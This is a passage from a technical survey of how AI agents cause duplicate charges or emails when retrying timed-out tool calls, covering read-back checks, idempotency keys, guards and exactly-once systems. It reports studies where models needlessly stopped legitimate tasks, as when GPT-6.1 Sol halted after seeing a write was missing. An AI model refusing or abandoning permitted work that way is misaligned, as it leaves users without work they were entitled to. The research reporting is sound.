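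Step 7 is also weak because, in the published pseudocode, the wrapper reports failure right after its last retry without reading the response. "Failure" can therefore mean that the charge never happened, that its outcome is unknown, or that the last retry worked. An agent that assumes the charge never happened may charge the customer again, much as the currency-exchange agent did after its wallet agent reported "failed".

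### A trial with 300 runs

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulated environment with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. They used the customer task and a task about recording an invoice, each at three fault levels. The probability of a timeout was 5% at the low level, 20% at the medium and 35% at the high. The simulator also injected delayed reads, partial writes and conflicts. They ran each task at each fault level 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times without it, for a total of 300 runs.

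| Task | Fault level | Runs with a duplicate, blind retries | Runs with a duplicate, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate a customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate a customer | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| Record an invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record an invoice | High | 76% | 20% |

At the high fault level, the wrapper also raised success on the customer task from 64% to 100%. The paper describes the drop in duplicates as significant in every setting, but in its table two of the six differences, both on the customer task, just miss the usual 5% threshold.

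The choice of baseline matters more, because Mansoor and colleagues instructed the baseline agent to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The trial therefore shows how much harm blind retries do, but not how much the wrapper would help a model that is free to check for itself, as frontier models usually do. The wrapped agent also sent keys, so the table does not isolate the effect of checking.

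A separate set of runs on the customer task comes closer to separating the effect of checking from the effect of retrying. Blind retries produced duplicates in about 42% of runs, checking and then retrying in 28%, and checking without retrying in 20%. Task success was also highest without retries, at 80% against 72%. The differences between the two checking methods may be due to chance, but they fit the paper's conclusion that most of the benefit came from checking and that each retry is another opportunity for error.

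### When is a retry justified?

Liu and colleagues give a rule for what an agent must know before it retries. Let *a* be the proposed retry, *o* what the agent has observed and *c* the tool contract. *W(o, c)* is the set of possible worlds that fit both the observation and the contract. The retry is justified if

ProtectedReplay(a, c) or, for every w in W(o, c), Terminal(w) and EffectFree(w).

ProtectedReplay means the retry has the same contents as the original request and carries an unexpired key that the service guarantees to honour for this operation. Terminal means the original attempt has ended and cannot take effect later, and EffectFree means it left no effect. Before retrying without a valid key, the agent must rule out both an existing charge and a future one in every world that is still possible. If no world fits because the observation contradicts the contract, the agent should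 treat this as an error, not as permission to retry.

Suppose the agent has looked for the $120 charge and found nothing. The number of charges that the customer ends up with depends on why the list was empty:

| What the agent does next | The first attempt failed | It is still running | It worked but is not visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retries without a valid key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
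| Does not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that retries without a valid key may get lucky and create only one charge. Liu and colleagues still count the retry as unsupported, because the same decision on the same evidence would have produced a duplicate in the other two worlds.

By this rule, step 6 of the wrapper is justified only if the service honours the key. When the verifier returns "false", the action has not taken effect yet, but the original request may still go through. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that without keys their method offers only "best effort protection". Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, where they separate a query's authority from its finality. A query can return the correct current number of charges while an older request is still on its way.

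*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) argues more generally that an ambiguous call can be resolved safely only with help from the service, such as a repeatable request that returns the original outcome, a status lookup or a lasting acknowledgement. It leaves the formal proof to future work.

*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) simulated a gate that allows a retry only after a status lookup has reported the original write as absent. The simulated service did not use keys to protect pending requests. When the lookup reported pending requests correctly, no sequence of up to four calls produced a duplicate. When it reported a pending request as absent, one check and one retry were enough to produce a duplicate.

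### How well checking worked in LIMBO

In Li's benchmark, agents that checked before resending after a lost acknowledgement created duplicates in 0.8% of runs when the service's reads were up to date and in 13.4% when the reads lagged.

Surprisingly, frontier models did better when they could not check at all. The figures cover lost acknowledgements, misleading errors, late commits and partial batches, for writes that were neither idempotent nor protected by a key:

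| Read path | Runs with a duplicate | What the agents mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 28% | Checked (96%) |
| Delayed | 31% | Checked (89%) |
| None | 13% | Asked the operator (87%) |

Agents that could look up whether an action had taken effect trusted what they saw, even when the effect had not appeared yet, while agents that could not look it up asked the simulated operator, who knew what had happened. The 13% therefore depends on an operator who always answers correctly, and a real employee might have only the same lagging list to check. It also comes from a single service, the social network that cannot list its posts.

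Agents sometimes waited before retrying after a late commit, but not for the right length of time. In 297 runs the agent resent the write within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of these runs ended with a duplicate. In another 123 runs it waited at least a minute, and all of them ended with a duplicate. Nearly all of those 123 runs involved lagging reads. The agents waited for the documented lag but counted it from the timeout error, and the write committed after that.

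Suppose an agent's request to send an email times out after 30 seconds. The email still goes out 90 seconds after the request, and it appears in the Sent folder two minutes later, at 210 seconds. If the agent waits two minutes after the timeout before checking the folder, it looks at 150 seconds, finds nothing and sends a second email.

Li also measured how much perfect checking would help by giving the software around four models access to the true current state. Exactly-once success rose only from 72% to 80%, because the current state doesn't include requests that haven't taken effect yet. When the software could also see pending requests, success reached 87%. Almost all the remaining duplicates were redeliveries of writes without keys.

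### A protective layer can help one model and harm another

Li built a more realistic layer, called the guard, which uses only information the service makes available. After an ambiguous error, the guard reads back before allowing an identical write. If the list lags, it reads again after the documented delay. It attaches keys where the service accepts them. If it can't verify a write, it blocks the repeat and prompts the agent to escalate. It also notes in the model's tool result that the outcome is unknown.

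| Fault | Duplicates without the guard | Duplicates with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 0% |
| Misleading server error | 21% | 0% |
| Partial batch | 25% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 68% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 74% |

The guard eliminated the duplicates that a read-back can prevent, so it helped most with models that didn't reliably check on their own. It raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash's exactly-once success rate from 59% to 76%, about level with the frontier models, while written advice to check before repeating an action raised it only to 67%. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77% with or without the guard because it was already checking.

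For GPT-6 Sol, the guard raised the duplicate rate in late-commit runs from 50% to 71%. The model asked the operator in 12% of these runs without the guard but in only 3% with it. The share of runs in which it checked and then retried rose from 59% to 88%. According to Li, the model left the problem to the guard because the guard's note said it would verify before any identical retry. But the guard's read-back could not detect a pending request either, so the guard allowed the retry.

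This explanation is plausible but not fully tested. Li found that removing the note from the guard did not change the duplicate rate, but tested this only on the two models that the guard helped most, which did not include GPT-6 Sol. Li suggests that such a layer should attach keys silently, or report that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

### How long should an agent wait?

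Waiting before checking can reliably show whether a request will take effect only if the service limits how late that can happen. Li tested software that assumes such a limit. When an agent tried to repeat an uncertain write, the software held the repeat until a set time after the original request, plus any documented lag, and then checked whether the original had taken effect. Li tested this with both of LIMBO's kinds of late commit, one with a fixed 90-second delay and one with a varying delay.

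| Assumed limit | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Minutes per run | Exactly-once success, varying delays | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added software | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| 0 seconds | 38% | 2.8 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 60 seconds | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| 120 seconds | 99% | 3.8 | Not tested | – |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| 15 minutes | Not tested | – | 71% | 14.3 |
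| 1 hour | Not tested | – | 84% | 49.9 |

When the delay is fixed, waiting long enough before checking solves the problem and adds about one minute per run. A wait that is slightly too short achieves almost nothing, because the check still happens before the effect appears.

When delays vary, waiting longer has diminishing returns. Li drew the delays from a range of 40 seconds to two hours, with each doubling equally likely. The range spans about seven and a half doublings, so doubling the wait catches only about another 13% of late requests. Software given the exact time each request would take effect reached 99% in 19.5 minutes per run, which means much of the hour was wasted on requests that had already finished. Li chose this distribution and did not measure it on a real service. If a service's delays are mostly short, a few minutes may be enough.

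### Blocking safe actions

An agent that never retries creates no duplicates this way, but it leaves every lost payment unmade. Suppose it finds no charge, and let *q* be the chance that the original has taken effect or still will. If a duplicate costs *D* and a missing payment costs *M*, retrying has an expected cost of *qD* and giving up has one of (1 − *q*)*M*. Retrying is better if

q < M / (M + D).

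A firm that considers a double charge nine times as bad as a missing one should let the agent retry if *q* is below 10%. Liu and colleagues' stricter rule forbids a retry without a key whenever a duplicate is possible, however unlikely. That may be right for a large transfer but too cautious for a calendar reminder.

Models can be too cautious to retry even when a retry is safe. Retinraj gave GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna tasks that asked for exactly one invoice, ticket or charge, and made the first write time out. When that write had never happened, the models completed the task in only 39 of 576 runs. Half of these runs included misleading advice in the error message, but this does not explain the result, because the models completed only 9 of 144 runs in a follow-up with neutral messages. GPT-6.1 Sol completed none of its 72 follow-up runs, although it made one call per run on average. That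 call must have been a status check, which typically showed that the write was missing, and the model still stopped.

The models had apparently taken "exactly one" to mean one attempt. Retinraj added a sentence explaining that the phrase referred to the final effect, not the number of tool calls, and completions rose to 142 of 144. In LIMBO, asking for each action to happen exactly once reduced duplicates without this side effect, so a firm should test its own wording for both duplicates and incomplete tasks.

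Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem with two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash. A safety check blocked harmful actions in every run. Given only evidence about what had happened, the models safely completed 9 of 58 cases, compared with 30 when a planning program also recommended the next step. In a separate comparison without language models, a simple program that checked and waited completed 28 of 37 cases, as many as the planning program.

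Xu's fault-injection tests show that preventing a duplicate does not establish whether the first attempt took effect. In 100 trials with lost or delayed responses, one version of the software caused no duplicate effects but left all 100 outcomes uncertain. A version that also reconciled its records with the service resolved all of them.

Blocking any write whose content matches an earlier one would catch most duplicates but could also stop writes that the task requires, according to *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026). If a customer buys the same $120 item twice, the second charge looks just like a duplicate of the first.

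In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng and colleagues measured how often three kinds of guard block safe actions. They used 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and changed something between the agent's read and its write. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless.

| The guard blocks the write if | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions, all decisions |
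|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The action's own conditions no longer hold | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three let an unsafe write through in this test. The guard that checks conditions looks best, but only if its conditions are complete. Zheng and colleagues tested five more hazards that its conditions did not cover, such as another job starting to use a file that the agent was about to delete. This guard allowed all five, while the version guard blocked three. For duplicates, the essential condition is that the effect does not exist yet. Without that condition, the guard let through unsafe writes in about 4% of decisions based on models' proposals.

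These guards test their conditions in the same database statement that performs the write. When the software checked first and wrote separately, and a change landed between the two steps, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. When changes were timed randomly, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe, because the gap between check and write was so short. An agent's own read-back leaves a longer gap, because the model has to read the result and generate its next call.

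The message an agent receives after a block affects what it does next. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and recorded how often four small models tried again. The models retried 48.2% of the time when the message gave only the version change and a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 26.6% when the message gave the correct current state, 5.2% when it also explained that a condition had failed, and 1.6% when it named the condition and gave the current value. A guard that stops a second $120 charge should therefore tell the agent that the first charge exists and include its record.

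## How do idempotency keys work, and how do agents defeat them?

An idempotency key lets an agent safely resend the $120 charge without first checking whether it went through. The client, usually the harness or a library below it, generates an identifier for the charge and sends it with the first request and any retry. The payment service stores the identifiers it receives, so it can answer a repeated request without charging the customer again. This works only if the service honours keys and every attempt carries the same one.

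### What the service does with a key

Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, describe how a server should respond to new and repeated keys. With the bookkeeping filled in, the procedure is:

1. The service looks up the key. If the key is new, the service records it as "running" in the same indivisible step.
2. If the key already exists, the service compares the request with the first one that carried the key. If they differ, it refuses the request.
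3. If they match and the first request is still running, the service refuses for now, and the client should try again later.
4. If they match and the first request has finished, the service returns the stored reply and does nothing else.
5. If the key was new, the service makes the charge.
6. It stores its reply next to the key and marks the key as finished.
7. After a set time, it deletes the key.

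Step 1 has to be indivisible because two copies of a request can arrive at almost the same moment. If looking up and recording were separate steps, both copies could find no record and charge the customer. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends a conditional write, a database command that adds a record only if none exists, so that only one copy's write succeeds.

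For the comparison in step 2, the service can store a fingerprint of the first request, such as a checksum of its full contents or of selected fields. Jena and colleagues also advise services to look up the key together with a client identifier. Otherwise, a client that guessed another client's key could receive the other client's stored reply.

The $120 charge comes out right in each of these cases, where the agent's call times out after 30 seconds and the harness resends it one second later:

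| | The reply gets lost | The service is slow | The first request is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the timeout | The service claims the key, charges $120 and stores its reply | The service claims the key and starts the charge | The request is still in the network |
| The retry arrives | The service returns the stored reply | The service answers "still running", and the harness waits | The service claims the key and charges $120 |
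| Afterwards | Nothing happens | The charge finishes, and the next retry gets the stored reply | The first request arrives and gets the stored reply |
| The customer pays | $120 | $120 | $120 |

No read-back could resolve the case in the last column, where a request arrives late. With an idempotency key, it doesn't matter which copy of the request arrives first.

A crash between steps 5 and 6 is harder to handle, because the customer has paid but the service has no reply to return. If the charge is only a row in the service's own database, the service can save the row and the reply in one transaction. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres*, a programmer's guide, treats such local changes as the easier case. If the service has to contact a card network, it can miss the network's reply and, like the agent, not know whether the charge went through. It should pass a key on to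 the card network, if the network accepts one. On a retry, a service like the one Leach describes recovers the state of the unfinished request and continues from there.

### Stored failures, mismatches and expiry

Services that accept keys don't all treat them alike. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* covers the company's main interface, API v1, and Ripple's *Idempotency* covers that of another payments company:

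| Situation | Stripe (API v1) | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| The first request succeeded | Returns the stored reply | Returns the stored reply |
| The first request failed partway | Returns the stored error | Has deleted the record, so the retry runs afresh |
| The first request is still running | Refuses the retry | Refuses the retry and suggests waiting one second |
| Same key, different contents | Returns an error | Returns an error |
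| How long keys last | At least 24 hours | No period stated |
| No key | Treats each request as new | Treats each request as new |

The biggest difference concerns failures. Suppose the service charges the customer, hits an internal fault and returns a general server error. Under Stripe's rule, every retry with the same key gets the same error. The customer pays only once, but the agent can't learn from retrying whether the charge exists. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* calls the outcome indeterminate, tells clients to look up the charge, and warns them not to retry with a new key until they know what happened to the original request. If an agent decides from the repeated error that its key is broken and retries with a new one, it can charge the customer twice.

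Ripple's rule lets a retry complete the task after a failure, but it is safe only if failed requests have no lasting effects. If the money had already moved when the service deleted the record, the retry would move it again.

Stripe's newer interface, API v2, tries to avoid both problems. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, the API reruns failed or partly failed work without repeating side effects, and returns an error if that is no longer possible. Even in API v1, Stripe doesn't store the error if it rejects a request before starting the work, for example because a parameter is invalid or the client has sent too many requests. The client can then fix the problem and try again.

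An agent can also misread a refusal. If the first request is still running when the client retries, Stripe returns error code 409. The client should then wait and resend the same request with the same key, because a new key could start a second charge. When Stripe returns a stored reply, it adds the header "Idempotent-Replayed: true", so the harness can detect that an earlier attempt reached Stripe.

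Once a key has expired, the service treats a retry as a new request. Suppose the reply to a charge gets lost on Friday evening and the workflow waits until Monday for a manager's approval to continue. If the harness then resends the charge with its original key, Stripe may have deleted the key, in which case it will charge the customer again. Stripe therefore advises clients not to retry with either the old key or a new one more than 24 hours after the original request, and to find out whether that request succeeded instead.

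How long a key lasts differs between services, and between a service's test and live systems. Keys last 48 hours at Lead Bank and 30 days in Stripe's API v2. At the payment company Checkout.com, according to its manual page *Idempotency* (2024), they last 24 hours by default on the live system but only 120 seconds on the test system. An agent that waits three minutes before retrying would therefore create duplicates on the test system but not on the live one. If an agent wrongly assumes that keys last forever, a short outage on the live system would not reveal the mistake, because the keys would still be valid when the agent retried.

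### Why a key works where checking fails

Li's Proposition 1 showed that an agent cannot rely on read-backs if a request may take effect at any later time. Proposition 2 in the same paper shows that keys remove this problem. Li assumes that the service

- executes each key at most once,
- returns the original outcome when a key repeats, and
- resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped.

Under these conditions, an action takes effect exactly once if the agent resends the request with the same key until the service acknowledges it. This holds for all five hidden outcomes. The action takes effect at most once because every copy of the request carries the same key, including a late original and any copy that the network delivered twice. It takes effect at least once because the agent stops only when the service has acknowledged the action.

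| Hidden outcome of the first request | What a retry with the same key does |
|---|---|
| Never executed | Performs the action |
| Lost acknowledgement | Returns the original reply |
| Late commit | Performs the action, and the late original then has no effect |
| Partly executed | Performs only the missing part |
| Redelivery | The agent has no reason to retry, and the second copy has no effect |

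The agent doesn't have to know which row it is in, because sending the same request again is safe in all of them.

The proof relies on conditions that a real system may not meet. The first request must carry the key, because the service cannot connect a later key to a request that had none. The service must also eventually acknowledge the action, and Stripe's API v1 may not do so if it has stored an error. The agent then still causes at most one charge, but it can never find out by resending whether the charge was made.

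The service also has to store the key for longer than any copy of the request can take to arrive. If it deletes keys after 24 hours and a copy arrives after 25, it runs the copy as a new request. Keys therefore still require a limit on delays, but a 24-hour limit is much easier to meet than a one-minute limit, and the agent doesn't have to wait for it to pass before retrying.

### Three ways to make a key

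The service only compares keys. Whoever makes them decides which requests count as the same action.

One way to create a key is to generate a random identifier once for each intended action. Stripe and Jena and colleagues both recommend this, for example with a UUID, a standard format for long random identifiers. The harness has to save the identifier before sending the first request so that the identifier is still available after a crash. For workflows that re-run their own code after an interruption, AWS advises programmers to generate the key inside a step whose result the system saves. Otherwise, the code will produce a different key on the second run.

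Another way is to compute the key from the request with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, and two different texts almost never give the same one. AWS recommends hashing the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the body of the request. A process that takes over after a crash can then compute the key again, even if it wasn't saved. AWS warns against UUIDs "generated at retry time". This is consistent with Stripe's advice, because a random key works if the harness makes it before the first attempt and keeps it.

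*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* adds the time to the hash:

k = hash(agent, action type, payload, time window)

The payload is the contents of the request, and the time window is the period containing the current time, such as 12:00 to 12:05. Adding the window presumably lets the agent repeat an action later in the day without the service treating it as a retry.

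### How keys made from a hash go wrong

Suppose the agent emails a receipt that begins "Thank you for your payment of $120", and the call times out. The model writes the call again, but the receipt now begins "Thanks for paying $120". The hashes of the two texts differ, so the customer gets two receipts. Writing the amount as "120.00" instead of "120" can have the same effect. Ordinary programs usually resend a stored request unchanged, but a model writes each call from scratch. In the checkpoint experiment described earlier, the model even gave a transfer a new reference number after the restore.

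The harness can avoid this by hashing only the fields that identify the action, such as the customer and the invoice number. In Pan and Hou's design, each tool's description lists the fields that make up its key.

A saved random key stays the same when the model rewords the request, but the service may refuse the retry because its contents differ from the original. The refusal prevents a second receipt, but the agent may then try a new key, which would create one. A harness should therefore save the original request with its key and resend both, instead of sending the model's new version.

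Time windows create another problem. Suppose the windows are five minutes long and the agent attempts the charge at 12:04:50 and again at 12:05:10. The number of a window is the time since noon divided by its length, rounded down:

⌊290 s / 300 s⌋ = 0, but ⌊310 s / 300 s⌋ = 1.

The attempts are 20 seconds apart, but they get different keys and the customer pays $240. If the first attempt is equally likely to come at any moment, a retry 20 seconds later crosses a window boundary one time in 15. With one-hour windows, this falls to one time in 180, but the service is then more likely to treat a deliberate repeat as a retry.

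The wrapper by Mansoor and colleagues computes a key once and uses it for all its own attempts, so a boundary between those attempts does not change the key. The risk arises when the key is computed again, as can happen if the wrapper stops retrying and reports a failure, and the model then calls the tool a second time.

Hashing can also prevent an effect that the user wanted. Suppose a customer asks the agent to send a friend two identical $50 gift cards. The two requests have the same contents and therefore the same key. The service issues one gift card and answers the second request with the stored reply to the first. The agent sees two successes and reports two gift cards, but the friend receives one.

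For this reason, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, prefers to let the caller supply an identifier that shows whether two requests are the same, rather than guess from their contents. AWS's *New Amazon Builders' Library Article* (2021) announced an article on the subject by the engineer Malcolm Featonby, and Hypothesis, a web annotation site, reproduces a passage from it. Featonby gives the example of a customer who asks to rent two identical servers and may want both.

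When a model makes the same call twice, the harness can't tell whether the second call is a retry or a request for a second gift. A retry by the model creates a duplicate if the harness gives every call a new random key, but if identical calls get the same key, the second gift is never sent. Before it sends anything, the harness needs a list of the intended actions, each with its own name, such as "gift 1" and "gift 2". It can then save a random key under each name or include the name in the hash. Sometimes the task already supplies a name. Stripe, for example, suggests using a shopping cart's identifier, so that submitting the same cart twice creates only one order.

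The number of effects under each method, assuming that the service honours keys, is:

| What happens | Random key, saved once per intended action | Hash of the whole request | Hash with a five-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical retry after 20 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1, or 2 across a boundary |
| Reworded retry | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Identical retry after a crash | 1 if the key survived, otherwise 2 | 1 | 1, or 2 across a boundary |
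| Two identical gifts, one minute apart | 2 | 1 | Usually 1 |

Models sometimes make keys themselves. In one of Li's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 retried a post about a software release with the key "lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon", built from the product, the version, the task and the social network. The model could probably reconstruct a descriptive key like this if the key dropped out of its context. But two agents working on the same release could also arrive at the same key for different posts.

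### What agents did when every service accepted keys

In LIMBO's standard setup, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept a key: charges and posts on the social network Mastodon. Li also tested a version in which all eleven accept a key. The tool descriptions explained the new option, and nothing else changed. Across four models, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents sent keys in 98% of the runs with a fault.

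Li also combined this version with the guard described earlier, which attaches keys automatically:

| Fault | Duplicates in the standard setup | Keys accepted everywhere | Keys accepted everywhere, with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Misleading server error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Partial batch | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

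Keys helped most with late commits and redeliveries, where better checking had achieved little. They also saved time. When the delays of late requests varied, agents with keys completed the task exactly once in 92% of runs and needed less than a minute of simulated time per run. Software that waited an hour before checking did so in 84% of runs and needed about 50 minutes.

The difference between models shrank too, at least for writes that accept keys. In the standard setup, frontier models attached a key to such writes in 98% of runs where the fault could cause a duplicate, and weaker models did so in 85%. The frontier models duplicated 1.5% of these writes. When Li ran GPT-5.6 Sol in four harnesses, it duplicated effects in 35% to 37% of runs where the fault could cause a duplicate, and in none once every service accepted keys.

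To find out where the remaining duplicates came from, Li examined the retries after late commits:

| Keys on the original request and the retry | Retries | Share that led to a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The same key on both | 432 | 0% |
| No key on the original | 56 | 68% |
| A new key on the retry | 2 | 100% |

The zero in the first row is expected, because Li programmed the simulated services to honour keys. It confirms that the simulator behaves as Proposition 2 requires, but it does not measure how reliably real services honour keys. The other rows are more informative about agents. In 58 of the 490 retries (about 12%), the keys did not match, even though the tool descriptions explained how to use them.

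In nearly all of these mismatches, the original request had no key. An agent may see no need for a key until something goes wrong, when it is too late to add one to the original request.

In the two cases with a new key, the agent had changed the key for the retry. Li gives the example of a key with "-retry1" added to the end, which makes the service treat the retry as a separate action. Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any different key that the model supplies on a retry.

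### Keys that the service ignores

An idempotency key does nothing if the service doesn't support it. The agent may not notice, because many services ignore parts of a request they don't recognise and send a normal-looking reply. Jena and colleagues point out that a client cannot assume a server will act on a key unless the client already knows that the server supports keys.

UndoBench found that keys helped little in that situation. In the experiment with two Llama models described earlier, plain retries led to duplicates in 53% of 960 trials. When Sah and colleagues repeated the trials with a key on every write, computed from the task, the tool's name and the call's contents, duplicates still occurred in 45% of them.

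Only 3 of the 12 workflows used a service that honoured the keys, and these produced no duplicates. In another three, the operation was harmless to repeat or a uniqueness rule blocked the second copy, so there were no duplicates for the keys to prevent. The services in the remaining six ignored the keys, and the harness caused duplicates in 436 of 480 trials. Overall, trials with duplicates fell by 76, entirely because of subscription renewals (48 to 0) and wire transfers (28 to 0).

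Sah and colleagues then made the services in all 12 workflows honour keys. They tested this with two larger models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and none of the 960 trials produced a duplicate. The same two models had a duplicate rate of 58% with plain retries, which is a fairer comparison than the 45% from the Llama models. The change also helped the agents finish their work. On tasks they could complete when there was no fault, they recovered from the fault in 97% of trials, compared with 33% when most services ignored the keys.

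They still failed in 21 of these trials, for reasons unrelated to duplicates. In 17, the request to the model failed or the model returned an invalid response before any tool call. In the other four, the service recognised the repeated request correctly, but the model made an unusable call in a later step.

The simulated services kept their keys in memory for one run, so the experiment did not test expired keys or a service that restarts and loses its records. The keys came from a hash of the request, and Sah and colleagues assumed that two identical calls within a task always mean the same action. That assumption would have merged the two gift cards.

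A further experiment interrupted workflows when only some parts of a change had taken effect. Agents that sent keys recovered in none of the 315 trials they could otherwise have completed, and 82% of all trials in this condition produced a duplicate. Sah and colleagues conclude that keys for single calls cannot repair a half-finished change. This is plausible and fits the requirement in Proposition 2 that an interrupted batch must resume where it stopped. But the services in these four workflows did not keep track of keys, so the result can't show how well keys would work with services that do.

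### When the model picks the wrong key

Even when a service honours keys, a model may choose the wrong one if several appear in its context. Liu and colleagues tested this in RetryBench's Study 1, again with a timeout followed by an empty lookup. In the prompt, they gave the model the original request's key and told it that the service would recognise that key for 24 hours and that a different key would offer no protection. The right choice was therefore to retry with the original key.

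In some versions, the prompt also contained one extra line with a second key, which was not valid for this request. Only the description of that key varied. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions with each version:

| Description of the extra key | Retried with the valid key | Retried with the wrong key | Left the matter unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
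| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

The label "Candidate recovery key" may have suggested to the model that the key was for retries. The label "Unrelated key string" never led the model to use the wrong key, but it made the model give up in almost half of the decisions, even though the valid key was still available. This label would have scored as well as "Alternative key string" on a test that counted only duplicates.

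The pattern held when Liu and colleagues tried three other phrasings of each description. With phrases such as "Possible recovery key", the model used the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions and the wrong one in 37. With neutral phrases such as "Another key string", it used the valid key in 113 of 120 and never used the wrong one. Results also varied with the phrasing within a group. The model used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the other key as "not suggested for use", but in only 25 of 40 when the prompt described it as "not an endorsement".

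GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose the valid key in all 40 decisions with each of the original descriptions, so this weakness does not affect every model. The study tested only single decisions in four software tasks, with the models' reasoning switched off, and Liu and colleagues chose the phrases themselves. They also don't estimate how often a second key appears in real work, though one could easily appear in a tool's log or an example the agent has retrieved. If the harness stores the key and attaches it to every attempt, the model doesn't have to choose one.

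## What do systems that promise exactly-once execution deliver?

Software that promises "exactly-once" execution usually delivers a request as many times as necessary and discards the extra copies, much as a payment service does with an idempotency key. To recognise a copy, the software needs a record of what it has already done. It can fully rely on that record only if it saves the record and the change together, in one indivisible step. A database can do this for its own rows but not for a charge at another company, so running an agent on such software may not prevent double charges. Which changes the promise covers depends on the system.

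### Where earlier systems drew the boundary

TCP numbers the bytes it sends so that each arrives once and in order. This guarantee lasts only as long as the connection. If the connection breaks and the harness opens a new one to resend the $120 charge, TCP treats the second request as new data.

A remote procedure call lets a program run code on another computer almost as if that code were local. *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes a version in which the caller's machine resends each packet until it gets an answer, so the server may receive several copies. Every new call from a process carries a higher number than its last one. The server stores the latest number from each process and discards any packet whose number is not higher. If the call returns, the procedure has run "precisely once". If the call fails, the procedure has run once or not at all,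 and the caller does not learn which.

An agent whose call times out also can't tell whether the action ran. Birrell and Nelson's calls had no time limit, so a caller kept waiting as long as the server answered occasional test messages, and a slow server alone didn't create this uncertainty. However, the call numbers prevent duplicates only within a single call. If a program catches the failure and calls again, the new call gets a new number, and the server runs the procedure again.

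Lee, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency*, extended the protection to server crashes. Their software, RIFL, saves a completion record, containing the call's identifier and result, in the same indivisible step as the change. If the server crashes and another takes over its data, the record moves with the data, so a retry still finds it and gets the original result. In the storage system where Lee and colleagues tested it, RIFL added about half a microsecond to a 13.5-microsecond write.

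Unlike Stripe's keys, RIFL's records have no fixed expiry time. Lee and colleagues rejected fixed expiry because a client cut off for long enough could repeat an operation without anyone noticing. Instead, each client must keep renewing a lease, which the server checks on every call. If the lease had run out over the weekend, RIFL would have refused the harness's Monday retry of the charge whose reply was lost on Friday. The resulting error would not show whether the first charge had worked, but the harness could act on it, and the customer would not have paid twice.

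RIFL's exactly-once guarantee ends if the client loses its state. Lee and colleagues give the example of a web server that completes an operation but crashes before answering the customer's browser, which may then send the request again. The browser could use the same mechanism, but "the ultimate client is a human", and people don't assign identifiers to their requests. They suggest making effects visible, so that a customer can check the order history before ordering again. In an agent system, the harness can store identifiers as reliably as a server can. A model that has lost its history is more like the customer whose browser crashed, and has to check whether an action already took effect before repeating it.

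The messaging system Kafka limits its exactly-once guarantee to its own storage. Suppose a program reads orders from Kafka and writes invoices back to it. Kafka can save each invoice in the same transaction as the program's position (how far it has read). After a crash, Kafka has either both or neither, so the program does not write an invoice twice.

If the program charges a card instead, it must save its position either before or after the charge. Saving it before can lose a charge, and saving it after can repeat one. According to Apache Kafka's manual, exactly-once delivery to other systems "generally requires cooperation with such systems". A program that writes to a database can achieve exactly-once delivery by storing its position there, in the same transaction as its output, but an email service has no place to store it.

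The manual also advises users to "read the fine print" of exactly-once claims, and this applies to Kafka too. By default, programs that read from Kafka see messages from transactions that the sender has aborted. An agent with this setting could charge a customer on an aborted instruction, then charge them again when the sender repeats the instruction in a new transaction.

Brooker knew of no neat way to make all kinds of side effects happen once, even if a queue delivered every task exactly once. Brooker suspected that no such way exists and recommended idempotent tasks as the simplest practical answer.

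| System | What happens once | Where the guarantee ends |
|---|---|---|
| Birrell and Nelson's remote calls | The procedure behind a call that returns | When the call fails |
| RIFL | A change to stored data, even if the server crashes | When the client loses its state |
| Kafka transactions | The output that a program writes to Kafka | At any system outside Kafka |

### How durable execution works

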